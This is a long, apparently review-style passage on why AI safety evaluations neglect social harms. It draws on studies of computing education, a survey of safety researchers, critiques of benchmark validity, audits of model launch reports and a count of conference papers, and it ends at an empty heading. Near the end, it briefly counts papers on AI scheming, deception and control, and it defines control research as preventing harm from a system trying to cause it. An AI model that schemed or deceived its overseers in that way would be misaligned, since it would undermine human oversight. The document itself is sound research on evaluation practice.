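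Ratings differed more between countries than between kinds of teaching. American students gave the highest ratings and Dutch students the lowest. Either students arrive with quite different views, or people in different countries use rating scales differently. Frye and Streiner surveyed only first-year students, so they could not test whether concern declines.

A study at California State University should test whether the decline Cech found also occurs in a more diverse student body. Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, criticize Cech's sample as mostly white and wealthy. Only about 20% of students in the California system are white, and half of its undergraduates receive Pell grants, federal aid for students from lower-income families. They cite research finding that students of color in science and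 engineering value working for social change more than their white classmates do, so the decline might be smaller there or not happen at all.

Their paper describes a planned study and reports no results. The study would survey students on five campuses every year from fall 2025, using Cech's questions and new ones about military contractors. Students who started that fall won't reach their fourth year until fall 2028. The survey also gives students a summary of their college's ties to military contractors, which could affect their answers the following year. The plan again covers only engineering students, so it can show whether the decline occurs among a different group of students, but not whether engineering courses cause it.

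### How a programming course separates code from people

Cech studied engineering students in general, but many people who evaluate AI systems have a background in computer science. The anthropologist Samantha Breslin did fieldwork in an undergraduate computer science program in Singapore, where she observed eight courses across all four years and interviewed students, professors and administrators. Her post on CASTAC's anthropology blog, *Cultures of Trust in Computing and Beyond*, describes how students learned to recognize good code.

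Computing students learn to check whether code passes tests, whether it follows a standard style, and how quickly the number of steps grows as the input gets larger. A unit test, for example, runs one piece of a program by itself and compares the result with the one the programmer expected. None of these checks depends on who wrote the code or where anyone will use it. Breslin argues that students learn to separate the social from the technical, and themselves from their code.

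Breslin calls a related process "rendering technical". In *Learning computer science was hard*, a master's thesis in education, Halmaghi (2019) explains it as translating reality into code and algorithms, so that students come to see the world as problems a computer can solve. The translation works only if students reduce or omit the social, cultural and political parts of reality. For example, a student who wants to help a library with overdue books might write a program to predict which borrowers will be late, and no longer consider whether fines keep poor families away from the library.

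These habits let thousands of strangers work on the same program, because they can check one another's code without knowing or trusting one another. A capability test of a language model has much the same form as a unit test, so an engineer who learned on unit tests may well find it natural to check for harm this way. But an evaluator without that training might choose the same test because it takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat.

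Courses also teach students not to question the task. *Do Abstractions Have Politics?* (2021) criticizes data structures and algorithms classes for this, because students implement a specification and compare solutions by behavior and efficiency without asking whether the specification is good.

Students learn some commercial priorities in class. In *The politics of curriculum*, Catanzariti (2024) describes joining the teaching team of a robotics project course at the University of Edinburgh as a science and technology studies scholar. Students had to build a complex system that solved a "practical and useful problem", but what counted as useful was not open to discussion. The course rewarded complexity, so some teams added features that users didn't necessarily need, such as cameras for navigation where a less intrusive method was available. It also strongly emphasized whether a project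 could sell, which often reinforced students' assumption that low cost should come before quality of care.

If an evaluator learned priorities like these in college and then joined a company that shared them, both training and incentives could explain the evaluator's priorities. Catanzariti suspects that money also affects the curriculum, because computer science departments often get grants from industry and the military, which don't prioritize research on a technology's social side.

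### Critical CS1: rebuilding the first course

A different kind of course might teach students not to set social context aside. James Malazita, a science and technology studies scholar at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York, tried this with "Critical CS1", a version of the introductory programming course built around feminist and critical race theory. According to the course's web page, it was piloted in 2017 and is meant to keep the technical rigor. The National Endowment for the Humanities funded it, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education.

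RPI's *Sample Syllabus* pairs technical concepts in Python with social content and a reading each week. The homework draws on both, so that ethics doesn't become a separate exercise. The course is designed for a computer scientist and a science and technology studies scholar to teach together.

In *Infrastructures of Abstraction* (2019), Malazita and Resetar report that the structure of the curriculum, the university's IT systems, the classroom culture and the practice of coding itself all worked against the course. In their view, these also reproduced patterns that marginalized students in the course.

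Such obstacles are easy to imagine even where everyone means well. A first course has to prepare students for the second, and time spent on race theory leaves less for loops and functions. Grading software can check whether a program's output is correct, but not whether the computation was worth doing. Writing code also requires constant abstraction, and some students will have enrolled simply to learn programming.

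Malazita and Resetar argue that the word "abstraction" is a barrier to joint courses between computer science and the humanities, even though it looks like common ground because both use it. The two fields mean different things by the word, and in practice the computing meaning dominates.

This was one course at one university, described by the person who started the course and a co-author with a degree from the same university. Still, the teacher was willing and had outside funding and a new syllabus, and the old priorities came back through the curriculum and the software. That suggests changing individual teachers' opinions would not be enough. It also makes the training explanation harder to separate from the incentives explanation, since a department's curriculum and grading systems reflect what it has the money and staff to do.

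### Philip Agre learns to read again

Philip Agre did his doctoral research at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, received his PhD in computer science in 1988, and later became a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), he describes how hard it was to stop thinking like an AI researcher.

As a graduate student, Agre could not find an original research topic. Every subject seemed to lead to a few technical solutions that somebody had already worked out. When he looked for ideas in other fields, he couldn't read their serious literature. He could follow the vocabulary, but he read every text as a description of how some mechanism worked. His training had taught him that language was either formal and precise or hopelessly vague, and that his job was to make vague language formal and precise. Philosophy that described what everyday life is like fitted neither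 category.

Agre started to break the habit by filling notebooks with detailed accounts of daily chores, including how silverware kept sliding toward the garbage disposal while he washed the dishes. The more he wrote, the less his life fit AI's theories, which held that people act by making a plan and carrying it out. He then sought out two critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and Lucy Suchman, who pointed him to philosophy and sociology. He understood the books only when he stopped translating them into mechanisms and learned their language on its own terms.

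Agre found it nearly impossible to explain this to colleagues, and he uses the word "planning" to show why. In AI, a plan was a structure of steps that worked much like a computer program, but researchers also applied the word to any orderly behavior. When Agre denied that people live by plans in the first sense, colleagues thought he was claiming that human behavior has no order at all. Evaluators could run into similar trouble with "safe" if they used it to mean both a high refusal rate on a test and what everybody else means by it.

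Colleagues also told Agre that if he had a better idea, he should build a system that beat theirs. He often encountered an explicit rule against criticizing others' work in any other way. A critic who objects that a test leaves people out can't succeed under that rule, because scoring higher on the same test doesn't change whom it covers.

Agre attributes only part of this to AI training. He says half of his problem was that he had arrived in graduate school knowing little besides math and computers. He also discusses military interest and funding. In 1987 Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, published a widely cited paper on Pengi, a program Chapman wrote with some help from Agre. Agre thinks some of the paper's popularity came from the US military's growing interest in battlefield robots, and admits he can't tell whether military thinking influenced the work without his noticing. A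 foundation that supported military research had also paid for his first five years of graduate school, and military-linked funding supported him while he spent months reading phenomenology and literary theory.

Agre and Chapman's attempt to build an alternative only partly succeeded. Their program Pengi played a video game by improvising rather than planning, but it still had an overhead view of its world, like the systems it was meant to replace. In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, Masís (2014) judges that Agre's lasting contribution was to push technical researchers to examine their own assumptions, more than to create a workable new kind of AI.

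### Deleting the patients who don't fit

Raman and colleagues, three women who are graduate students with training in computer science, describe something similar from a recent data science course. According to the instructions for an assignment on medical records, keeping the outlying patients would make the model worse. The women realized they were deleting the records of patients like themselves, because some of their own measurements fell outside the usual ranges.

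Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of 950 typical patients and 50% of 50 unusual ones. Its overall error rate is 12%. If someone deletes the unusual patients from the test data, the measured error rate falls to 10%, although the model is no better for anybody. Deleting them from the training data is a separate choice, which sometimes does help typical patients.

A discussion question in the assignment asked students to think about the people whose records they had dropped and how the model might fail them. The students then carried on with the cleaned data. Software graded the work, so they had nobody to argue with, and part of the credit for the final project depended on a leaderboard of scores on hidden data. Raman and colleagues had trusted that their professors knew best and blamed their unease on inexperience. They now think the assignment taught them that they could acknowledge a problem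 and then ignore it.

This complicates the training explanation, which predicts that omitted harms never come up. In this assignment, the harm came up as planned but changed nothing. An evaluator who learned this routine might write a thoughtful paragraph about a missing harm and still not test for it. To an outsider, the omission would look much like a deliberate priority. The assignment is also a reason for caution about Frye and Streiner's result, because the assignment put ethics inside a technical course, as they and Cech recommend.

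Graduate school added career pressure. When Raman and colleagues asked established researchers about the military uses of computer vision, they received well-meant warnings about becoming merely the "ethics person" in their labs. Such warnings give students an incentive to avoid these questions, even when they come as a mentor's advice.

They used autoethnography, in which researchers analyze their own experience. Over six months, they recorded 16 hours of discussion, separately looked for themes in the notes, and agreed on which ones mattered. They withhold many details to protect the people involved, and accept that this makes their account harder to judge. They say they are not offering a general theory. The professors might have had a good reason for the assignment, such as teaching one skill at a time, but the account doesn't include their side.

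Accounts like these are good evidence that something happens and of how it feels to the person involved. They can also reveal things that survey designers would be unlikely to ask about, such as Agre's reading of philosophy as a description of machinery. They are poor evidence of how common the experience is, because people who never felt constrained have little reason to write about it. *Critical Technical Awakenings* (Malik and Malik, 2021) brings together other writing by computer scientists who describe "waking up" from a narrow technical outlook, so Agre was not alone. But such a collection leaves out people who kept that outlook and people who never had it.

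These accounts also rely on memory, and Agre warns that his path sounds simpler in the retelling than it was at the time. No one can know what these writers would have noticed if they had studied sociology instead. If anything, they show that the habit can be broken, since all of them had technical training and came to object to it.

### No study reaches the evaluation team

Cech came closest to following students into work, but her last survey was 18 months after graduation and asked what engineers believed, not what they did. Breslin and Malazita studied classrooms. Agre, and Raman and colleagues, wrote about universities, and none of them describes choosing which harms a company or a government institute should test for. It is plausible that narrow courses lead to narrow safety evaluations, but nobody has traced the connection.

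A direct test would follow computing students and a comparison group from other subjects into jobs where they scope evaluations, and record which harms they propose, which they drop, and why they say they do so. That would take most of a decade and require access that companies may not grant. An easier test would compare the harms that teams with different educations list for the same model. Surveys of working researchers are easier still, but these people have already chosen a field, trained in it and spent years with an employer, so a difference between them could come from any of the three.

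## A survey of 93 researchers: what counts as evidence of harm

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them to learn why a field concerned with harm to people so rarely collects data from them.

Each respondent chose a main research area. The 32 technical researchers train models, test them or study their inner workings. The 26 sociotechnical researchers work in areas such as psychology, social science and human-computer interaction. Another 25 work on governance, meaning policy, law or economics, and 10 do normative work, such as philosophy. Bo and colleagues left the normative group out of most statistical comparisons because it was small.

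### Four harms and sixteen ways to study them

Bo and colleagues described four possible harms: AI coding assistants eroding programmers' skills, languages that AI handles badly dying out, biased tools swaying decisions by judges, doctors and employers, and AI with goals of its own causing human extinction. They chose biased decisions and extinction as high-risk harms, and biased decisions and skill erosion as harms that may already be happening. Respondents broadly agreed with this classification.

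For each harm, respondents rated the usefulness of four methods on a five-point scale. For skill erosion, two of the methods relied on people: consulting education experts and repeatedly testing a company's employees to see whether their programming got worse. The other two were writing guidelines for the AI based on theories of learning and running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

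Bo and colleagues then subtracted the ratings for non-human methods from the ratings for human methods. They modeled how this difference varied with the harm and the respondent's field, allowing for some people favoring human methods regardless of the harm. Sociotechnical researchers favored human methods by 0.74 points for a high-risk, current harm. The preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, about as if one in three of them had rated human methods a point lower. It was 0.24 points smaller among governance researchers, but that could easily be chance. Adding up the model's estimates gives the following preferences for human methods.

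| Harm | Sociotechnical | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (high risk, current) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction (high risk, future) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Skill erosion (low risk, current) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Loss of languages (low risk, future) | 0.03 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

For biased decisions, technical researchers also prefer human research, though less strongly than sociotechnical researchers do. The type of harm matters about as much as the respondent's field. The preference is 0.38 points lower for low-risk harms than for high-risk ones, and 0.33 points lower for future harms than for current ones.

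Researchers can't interview the victims of a harm that hasn't happened, so it makes sense to value research with human participants less when studying future harms. This may explain some of the difference between fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, find that AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety mostly tries to anticipate risks from what models can do. A researcher who works on future risks might favor automated tests for good reasons and then apply that preference to other harms.

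However, the survey gave each combination of risk and timing only one harm and its own list of methods. For extinction, the methods involving people were hiring experts to probe a system for weaknesses and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI. Respondents may have been judging those particular methods rather than research involving people in general.

Technical researchers also reported collaborating across fields less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They may be less interested or not know whom to ask. One philosopher told Bo and colleagues that it was hard to connect with experts in human-centered AI.

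Respondents in every group said they would value doing more human research than they currently do. This held for every type of research in the survey, from interviews to controlled experiments. Saying so in a survey is easy, so the answers may overstate how much more they would do if they could.

### Time, money and not knowing how

Bo and colleagues asked how much different obstacles had kept people from doing human research, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average, 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. The normative group rated lack of funding highest, and rated lack of collaborators above lack of time. Worries about careers averaged only 0.93.

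One technical researcher designed a study of how people interact with AI, using neuroscience methods, but the grant fell through and the study never happened. It would have cost about $300,000. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, so the same money could have paid for about 300 of them.

That comparison uses an expensive human study, but Bo and colleagues ran theirs with unpaid volunteers. The time a study takes may be harder to reduce than its cost. One interviewee had a colleague who was running large human studies and wanted to go back to benchmarks, which can give a good result in a few months. Companies also update their models often, so by the time a year-long study ends, hardly anyone may still use the model it tested.

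Shortages of time and money can explain why every group does less human research than it would like. They are a weaker explanation for why technical researchers value it less than sociotechnical researchers do, since Bo and colleagues found no significant differences between fields in how much these shortages affected researchers.

The fields did differ in whether people knew how to do human research. Technical researchers gave higher average ratings than sociotechnical researchers to uncertainty about methods (1.9 against 0.87) and to a preference for existing datasets (1.7 against 0.71). Governance researchers gave almost the same ratings as technical researchers, 1.9 and 1.8, though many of them presumably studied law, economics or politics. Sociotechnical researchers are therefore the unusual group, probably because studying people is a large part of their job. The ratings are consistent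 with people avoiding methods they never learned, but they give little support to the idea that a technical education in particular teaches people to set social context aside.

Some interviewees had reasonable doubts about the quality of research on people. A governance researcher thought that many existing experiments on how people use AI were badly designed and poorly controlled. Other doubts seemed to come from unfamiliarity. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence, such as interviews, might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale dismiss small studies, even though "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" by asking the right questions.

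Career pressure was low on average but severe for a few people. One doctoral student planned to fit social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research to an adviser focused on benchmarks. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Both had thought of the social questions but had reasons not to pursue them openly, which fits the incentives explanation better than the training one.

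### Why the survey can't isolate training

Bo and colleagues asked respondents for the level of their highest degree but not its subject. Respondents classified themselves by their current work, so a computer science graduate who now interviews chatbot users would probably count as sociotechnical. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one area. Bo and colleagues are academics in computer and information science, and all have done human research.

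The survey questioned each researcher only once, so it can't show whether a preference came before or after the researcher's training. It also can't detect the kind of omission that the training account predicts, in which the evaluator never thinks of a harm. The questionnaire named lost languages and supplied a way to study them, so respondents didn't have to think of either.

Bo and colleagues recruited most respondents through one conference, held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and the rest through social media and searches for authors. People who see no point in human research were probably less likely to attend such a mixed conference or to answer a long, unpaid survey about that research. Bo and colleagues infer that the real differences between fields are larger than those they measured, which is plausible, but they have no data on the people who did not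 take part. Only seven respondents worked in industry and two in government, so the survey provides little evidence about the people who scope evaluations at AI companies and government institutes.

### What a coding benchmark can't detect

The choice of method matters because some harms don't show up in a model's output. In a typical coding benchmark, an evaluator gives the model broken programs and calculates the share whose repaired versions pass a set of tests. This doesn't measure the skills of the people who use the model, so it can't reveal the skill erosion in Bo and colleagues' scenario.

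Anthropic (2025) found signs of that harm by talking to its own staff. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about using Claude at work. The survey results were mostly encouraging, and on average people thought Claude had made them 50% more productive. But in the interviews, some worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write code and to check Claude's. Staff also said they now went first to Claude with questions they used to ask colleagues. One person said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often."

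A model that scores higher on benchmarks could make this harm worse. If Claude answers nearly every question correctly, a junior engineer has even less reason to ask a senior one, and the senior engineer has fewer chances to notice what the junior one hasn't understood.

The interviews can't establish how common the problem is or whether anyone's skills had declined. The interviewees were also talking to their own employer about its main product. Rogelberg (2026) has since reported, in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, that some staff felt lonely because they dealt with coworkers less, though this evidence comes from the same company. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a study of 1,032 university students that linked dependence on AI to mental inertia and, through it, to a lower capacity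 for innovation. Researchers would need something like the repeated employee tests in Bo and colleagues' scenario to measure the loss of programming skill itself.

Once interviews have revealed a harm, an evaluator can often write a benchmark for part of it. Bo and colleagues' scenario includes one that measures whether an AI's answers leave programming decisions to the user. But someone has to identify the harm before a benchmark can be written for it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers had defined in advance. It also found that 68% use isolated exchanges with a model, which can't reveal a change that takes months.

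### From a word to a number

How an evaluator defines a harm can cause a test to miss it, even when it appears in a model's output. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, argue that AI evaluators should borrow a way of handling this from the social sciences, which have spent decades measuring disputed ideas such as democracy and media bias. Their framework has four levels, which they illustrate with text that demeans social groups.

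The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text. The evaluator narrows this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to observable patterns. The definition might cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and include patterns such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The evaluator then creates a measurement instrument, such as instructions for human annotators to count each pattern and a rule for adding up the counts. Applying the instrument to a sample of the model's output produces the measurements.

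Separating these levels helps distinguish two kinds of mistake. If annotators overlook a comparison to animals, the instrument is faulty. But a disabled person might point out that the definition itself omits the common pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". Suppose 1,000 replies contain 20 comparisons to animals or diseases and 80 uses of "inspirational" that disabled readers find demeaning. Annotators who applied the definition perfectly would report only the 20 comparisons, and checking their work would not uncover the other 80 cases.

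Wallach and colleagues expect the separation to bring more people into the debate. A user or a member of an affected group can dispute a definition in plain language, but would struggle to find the same choice in scoring code. Some evaluators object that they lack the time or budget to consult social scientists. Wallach and colleagues reply that the framework works without social scientists, but that consulting them is probably wise when the stakes are high. Wallach and colleagues give examples of problems the framework could catch, but don't test whether teams that use it produce better evaluations.

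According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often seem to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides figures on how carefully researchers connect the two. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at six leading AI conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

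About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data chosen because it was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a math exam that students take without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

These figures have limits. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. Most measured abilities such as reasoning or coding, so the weaknesses Bean and colleagues found are not confined to social harms. Since some researchers define "reasoning" loosely too, loose definitions of "harm" need not come from an aversion to social questions.

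Loose definitions affect safety scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning generally did, but those for bias or for refusing harmful requests often didn't. In many cases the two rankings were nearly unrelated, or models that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other. Desai and colleagues caution that this may be because "bias" covers several different things, not because the tests are badly made.

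BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a company could improve its BBQ result by making its model better at logic. They add that this is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model.

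Critics have pointed out such flaws for years, so ignorance alone can't explain why benchmarks remain popular. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that high scores bring prestige, citations and public trust, which gives well-funded labs a reason to keep competing for them. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a difficult math benchmark that OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, and the partnership stayed secret until the company announced o3. The case is good evidence that companies value high scores, but it doesn't show that benchmarks displace human research.

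Requiring evaluators to include people wouldn't necessarily help. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include human participants superficially to make a study look valid. For example, a company might ask a dozen employees to try a chatbot for an afternoon and then announce that it had tested the product with users. One way to recognize this, based on Wallach and colleagues' framework, is to check whether the participants could have changed the definition of harm. Disabled people who are only asked to count comparisons to animals have no more influence over the test than any other annotators. If they can add "inspirational" to the list of harms, the evaluation may find 100 cases instead of 20.

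## Audits of model reports and research papers: what is missing

Bo and colleagues asked researchers which evidence they value. Other teams have reviewed hundreds of company reports and tens of thousands of conference papers to count what companies and researchers publish. Some of their most striking results depend heavily on what each team chose to count.

### The gaps in October 2023

In an early count for the paper that introduced their three levels, Weidinger and colleagues listed every safety evaluation of a generative AI system that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 10, 2023. Of these evaluations, 85.6% tested capabilities, 9.1% dealt with human interaction, and 5.3% dealt with systemic impact (Google DeepMind, 2023).

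Some harms had very few tests at any level. The largest gaps were for leaks of private or hazardous information, loss of human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Tests for more familiar harms were often narrow. Of the 83 evaluations of how systems portray social groups, 60 covered only text. Several tests for discrimination covered only skin color or binary gender, and left out disability, age, religion and social class.

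Weidinger and colleagues also found only four evaluations of generated audio and none of generated video. They suggest that text systems attracted more research because they spread first. Tests usually take time to catch up with a new product, so a gap like this doesn't have to be explained by training or incentives.

Counting evaluations also exaggerates how much of researchers' effort goes into capability tests. If a team spends one year writing ten sets of test questions and the next year on a single study of users, it has divided its time equally, but ten of its eleven evaluations are capability tests. Still, this alone is unlikely to explain an imbalance as large as 85.6% to 5.3%. A year later, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), written by many of the same researchers, again found that most evaluations centered on the model and ignored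 its wider context.

### What 186 launch reports cover

Even when a test exists, companies may not use it or publish the result. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, checked what developers had published about seven impacts of their models. In a search that ended in October 2025, they collected 186 reports that developers released alongside a model, such as system cards and technical papers, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties.

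They scored each source from 0 to 3 on each impact. A report that didn't mention bias got 0, and one that only stated that the developer checks for bias got 1. A result on a named bias test earned 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret it earned 3. For financial and environmental costs, a developer could earn a point just by listing technical details that would let a reader estimate them, such as the type of chip and the hours of training. When two people scored the same item independently, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

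| Impact | Launch reports that cover it | Average score, all launch reports | Average score, reports that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
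| Data and moderation labor | 8% | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The averages are low mostly because developers often reported nothing about an impact. Each of the 186 reports was scored on seven impacts, and two-thirds of the 1,302 scores were 0. When developers did cover bias, they usually gave a concrete result.

Data and moderation labor is the work of labeling training data and screening harmful content, including the workers' pay and conditions. Only 15 of the 186 reports addressed it at all, and Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluation of it. Outsiders can test a model for stereotypes by asking it questions, but they can't find out how many people labeled its data, or in which countries, unless the developer or the workers tell them.

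Developers varied widely. The next table gives average scores for eight companies, with the number of launch reports in brackets.

| Company | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Labor | All seven impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (15) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta (8) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Cohere (6) | 1.83 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek (5) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.77 |
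| OpenAI (17) | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic (9) | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Mistral (11) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| xAI (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic has a reputation for caution and publishes long documents about severe risks, but it scored below DeepSeek overall, and none of its nine reports covered environmental costs.

The average score for reporting on the environment fell from 1.7 for models released in 2022 to 0.6 in both 2023 and 2024, and to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The score for bias fell less, from 0.9 in 2022 and 2023 to 0.6 in the next two years, and in the third quarter of 2025 it rose to its highest level since early 2023. Some of the decline probably comes from new companies that published very little, which would lower the average even if other companies reported as much as before. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines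 within companies. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early language models but mentioned it only vaguely in the report for its most recent one.

### The reasons developers gave

Reuel and colleagues showed charts of these gaps to ten people who work on models or evaluations and asked them for explanations. One person at a for-profit company said evaluations often happen only if they help the product sell, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. The same person said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and added, "it's something we downplay." Another thought companies leave out environmental impacts because the subject has become touchy and they don't want to look bad. A university researcher thought reputation also explains why sensitive content gets attention, since companies already treat toxic replies as a business risk, whereas bias and unequal performance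 are less likely to embarrass them.

Other answers were about measurement. One person found sensitive content easier to define and measure than the other impacts, and another said that designing new evaluation methods is incredibly time-consuming. Environmental impact depends partly on where a data center is, and some computing providers won't tell developers its zip code.

The fall in environmental reporting helps distinguish between these explanations. Developers reported environmental costs in 2022, and Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 across eight reports, so the task isn't too hard for a large company. Developers' education is also unlikely to have changed much in three years. Incentives are therefore the most plausible cause, though the main incentive may not be avoiding embarrassment about emissions. A company that stopped disclosing its chips and training time to keep them from competitors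 would also lose environmental points. Scores for financial cost, which reward the same details, fell from 0.6 in 2022 to 0.4 in 2025.

Differences between employers also suggest that technical training is not the main cause of the gaps. People who build language models probably have similar technical training wherever they work, so if training were the main cause, universities, nonprofits and companies should have left out much the same things. But university groups averaged 1.5 on environmental costs and nonprofits 1.3, against 0.6 for companies. On bias, companies did better, with 0.8 against 0.4 for universities and 0.5 for nonprofits. These comparisons are rough because only 20 of the reports came from universities and nonprofits.

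The reports contain little evidence that the gaps reflect deliberate priorities. Reuel and colleagues had a scoring rule for developers who stated that they had not evaluated an impact, but never needed to use it. A company may have set its priorities in private, but then outsiders can't check whether it compared the harms or overlooked some.

The interviews are fairly weak evidence. Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, and the researchers found them through their own contacts. The interview guide listed possible barriers, including time, legal risk and reputation, but had no question about education, so the answers can't count against the training account. One interviewee complained that data and moderation labor gets little evaluation or real discussion, which is closer to what the training account predicts.

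### A launch report is not a dedicated study

The audit's best-known result is that developers' own reports averaged 0.77 while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison is unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues found third-party studies by searching for the seven impacts, using terms such as "carbon" and "stereotype", and scored each study only on the impacts it covered. A paper about carbon emissions could therefore get 3 for the environment without getting 0 for privacy, whereas a launch report got 0 for every impact it left out.

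Without the zeros, launch reports average about 1.7, which cuts the gap roughly in half. The figure of 0.77 also mixes two kinds of document. Launch reports average only about 0.56 with the zeros included, while the studies that developers published later average about 2. Developers can evidently write a detailed evaluation when that is the document's purpose, but these later studies may come too late to help anyone choose a model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without an accompanying report, and its first fairness results appeared a year and a half later.

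All these scores measure only what developers publish. A company might test for bias thoroughly and keep the results to itself, which would fit the remark about downplaying it. A high score also doesn't mean that a test is good, because a developer could earn a 3 by fully describing a bias test that mostly measures logic.

The audit's own scope is also narrow. Reuel and colleagues used a taxonomy that separates what evaluators can check on a model by itself from effects on people and society, such as lost trust or growing inequality, and they scored only the first category. A developer could therefore get full marks without studying any users. Reuel and colleagues also excluded joint evaluations with organizations such as the UK AI Security Institute, because those dealt with subjects like biological weapons. As a result, the audit can't show whether developers neglected social impacts to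 concentrate on more severe risks.

### Safety papers at ten conferences

Companies take some of their tests from published research, so they may have no test to use for a harm that researchers ignore. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. From titles and abstracts alone, the models classified 2,182 papers as AI safety and 4,226 as AI ethics. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

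| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Mention race | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from a deployed system | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only eight safety papers mention race, six of them just as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black communities. Ethics papers use evidence from people far more often than safety papers do, but about nine in ten still use none.

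The 11.3% is an average over very different kinds of work. Over a third of the safety papers are about interpretability, which studies how a model works inside, and only 2% of these mention harm to people. This is unsurprising, since a paper on how a network stores facts doesn't obviously involve harm to anyone. The 91 papers that test models for harm and trustworthiness are more relevant to safety evaluation, and about 26% of them mention harm to people. None of the 91 treats race as more than an incidental topic, even though Silva and Oduro defined this category to include biased and unfair outputs.

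The models were given only abstracts, so a paper on jailbreaks could discuss victims at length elsewhere and not be counted. A second language model gave the same label as the first 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people. Errors on that scale could change the 11.3% figure by several percentage points but are very unlikely to close the gap with ethics.

Papers on the severe risks that many safety advocates stress are also rare. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception (14), dangerous capabilities (11), control (2) or biological risk (1). Control research is about preventing harm from an AI system even if the system is trying to cause it. Interpretability, attacks used to find a model's weaknesses, and training methods that make models behave as intended account for 72% of the papers.

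This fits poorly with the theory that researchers set everyday harms aside to concentrate on catastrophes. Convenience may explain more, since a university lab can cheaply attack a public chatbot and count the successes, while testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists and tight security. The 28 is also an undercount. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main topic, so research on reading a model's internal activity to catch deception would probably count as interpretability. They also left out preprints, workshop papers and company reports, where researchers publish much of their work on severe risks.

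### Sylvia Wynter's "Man"

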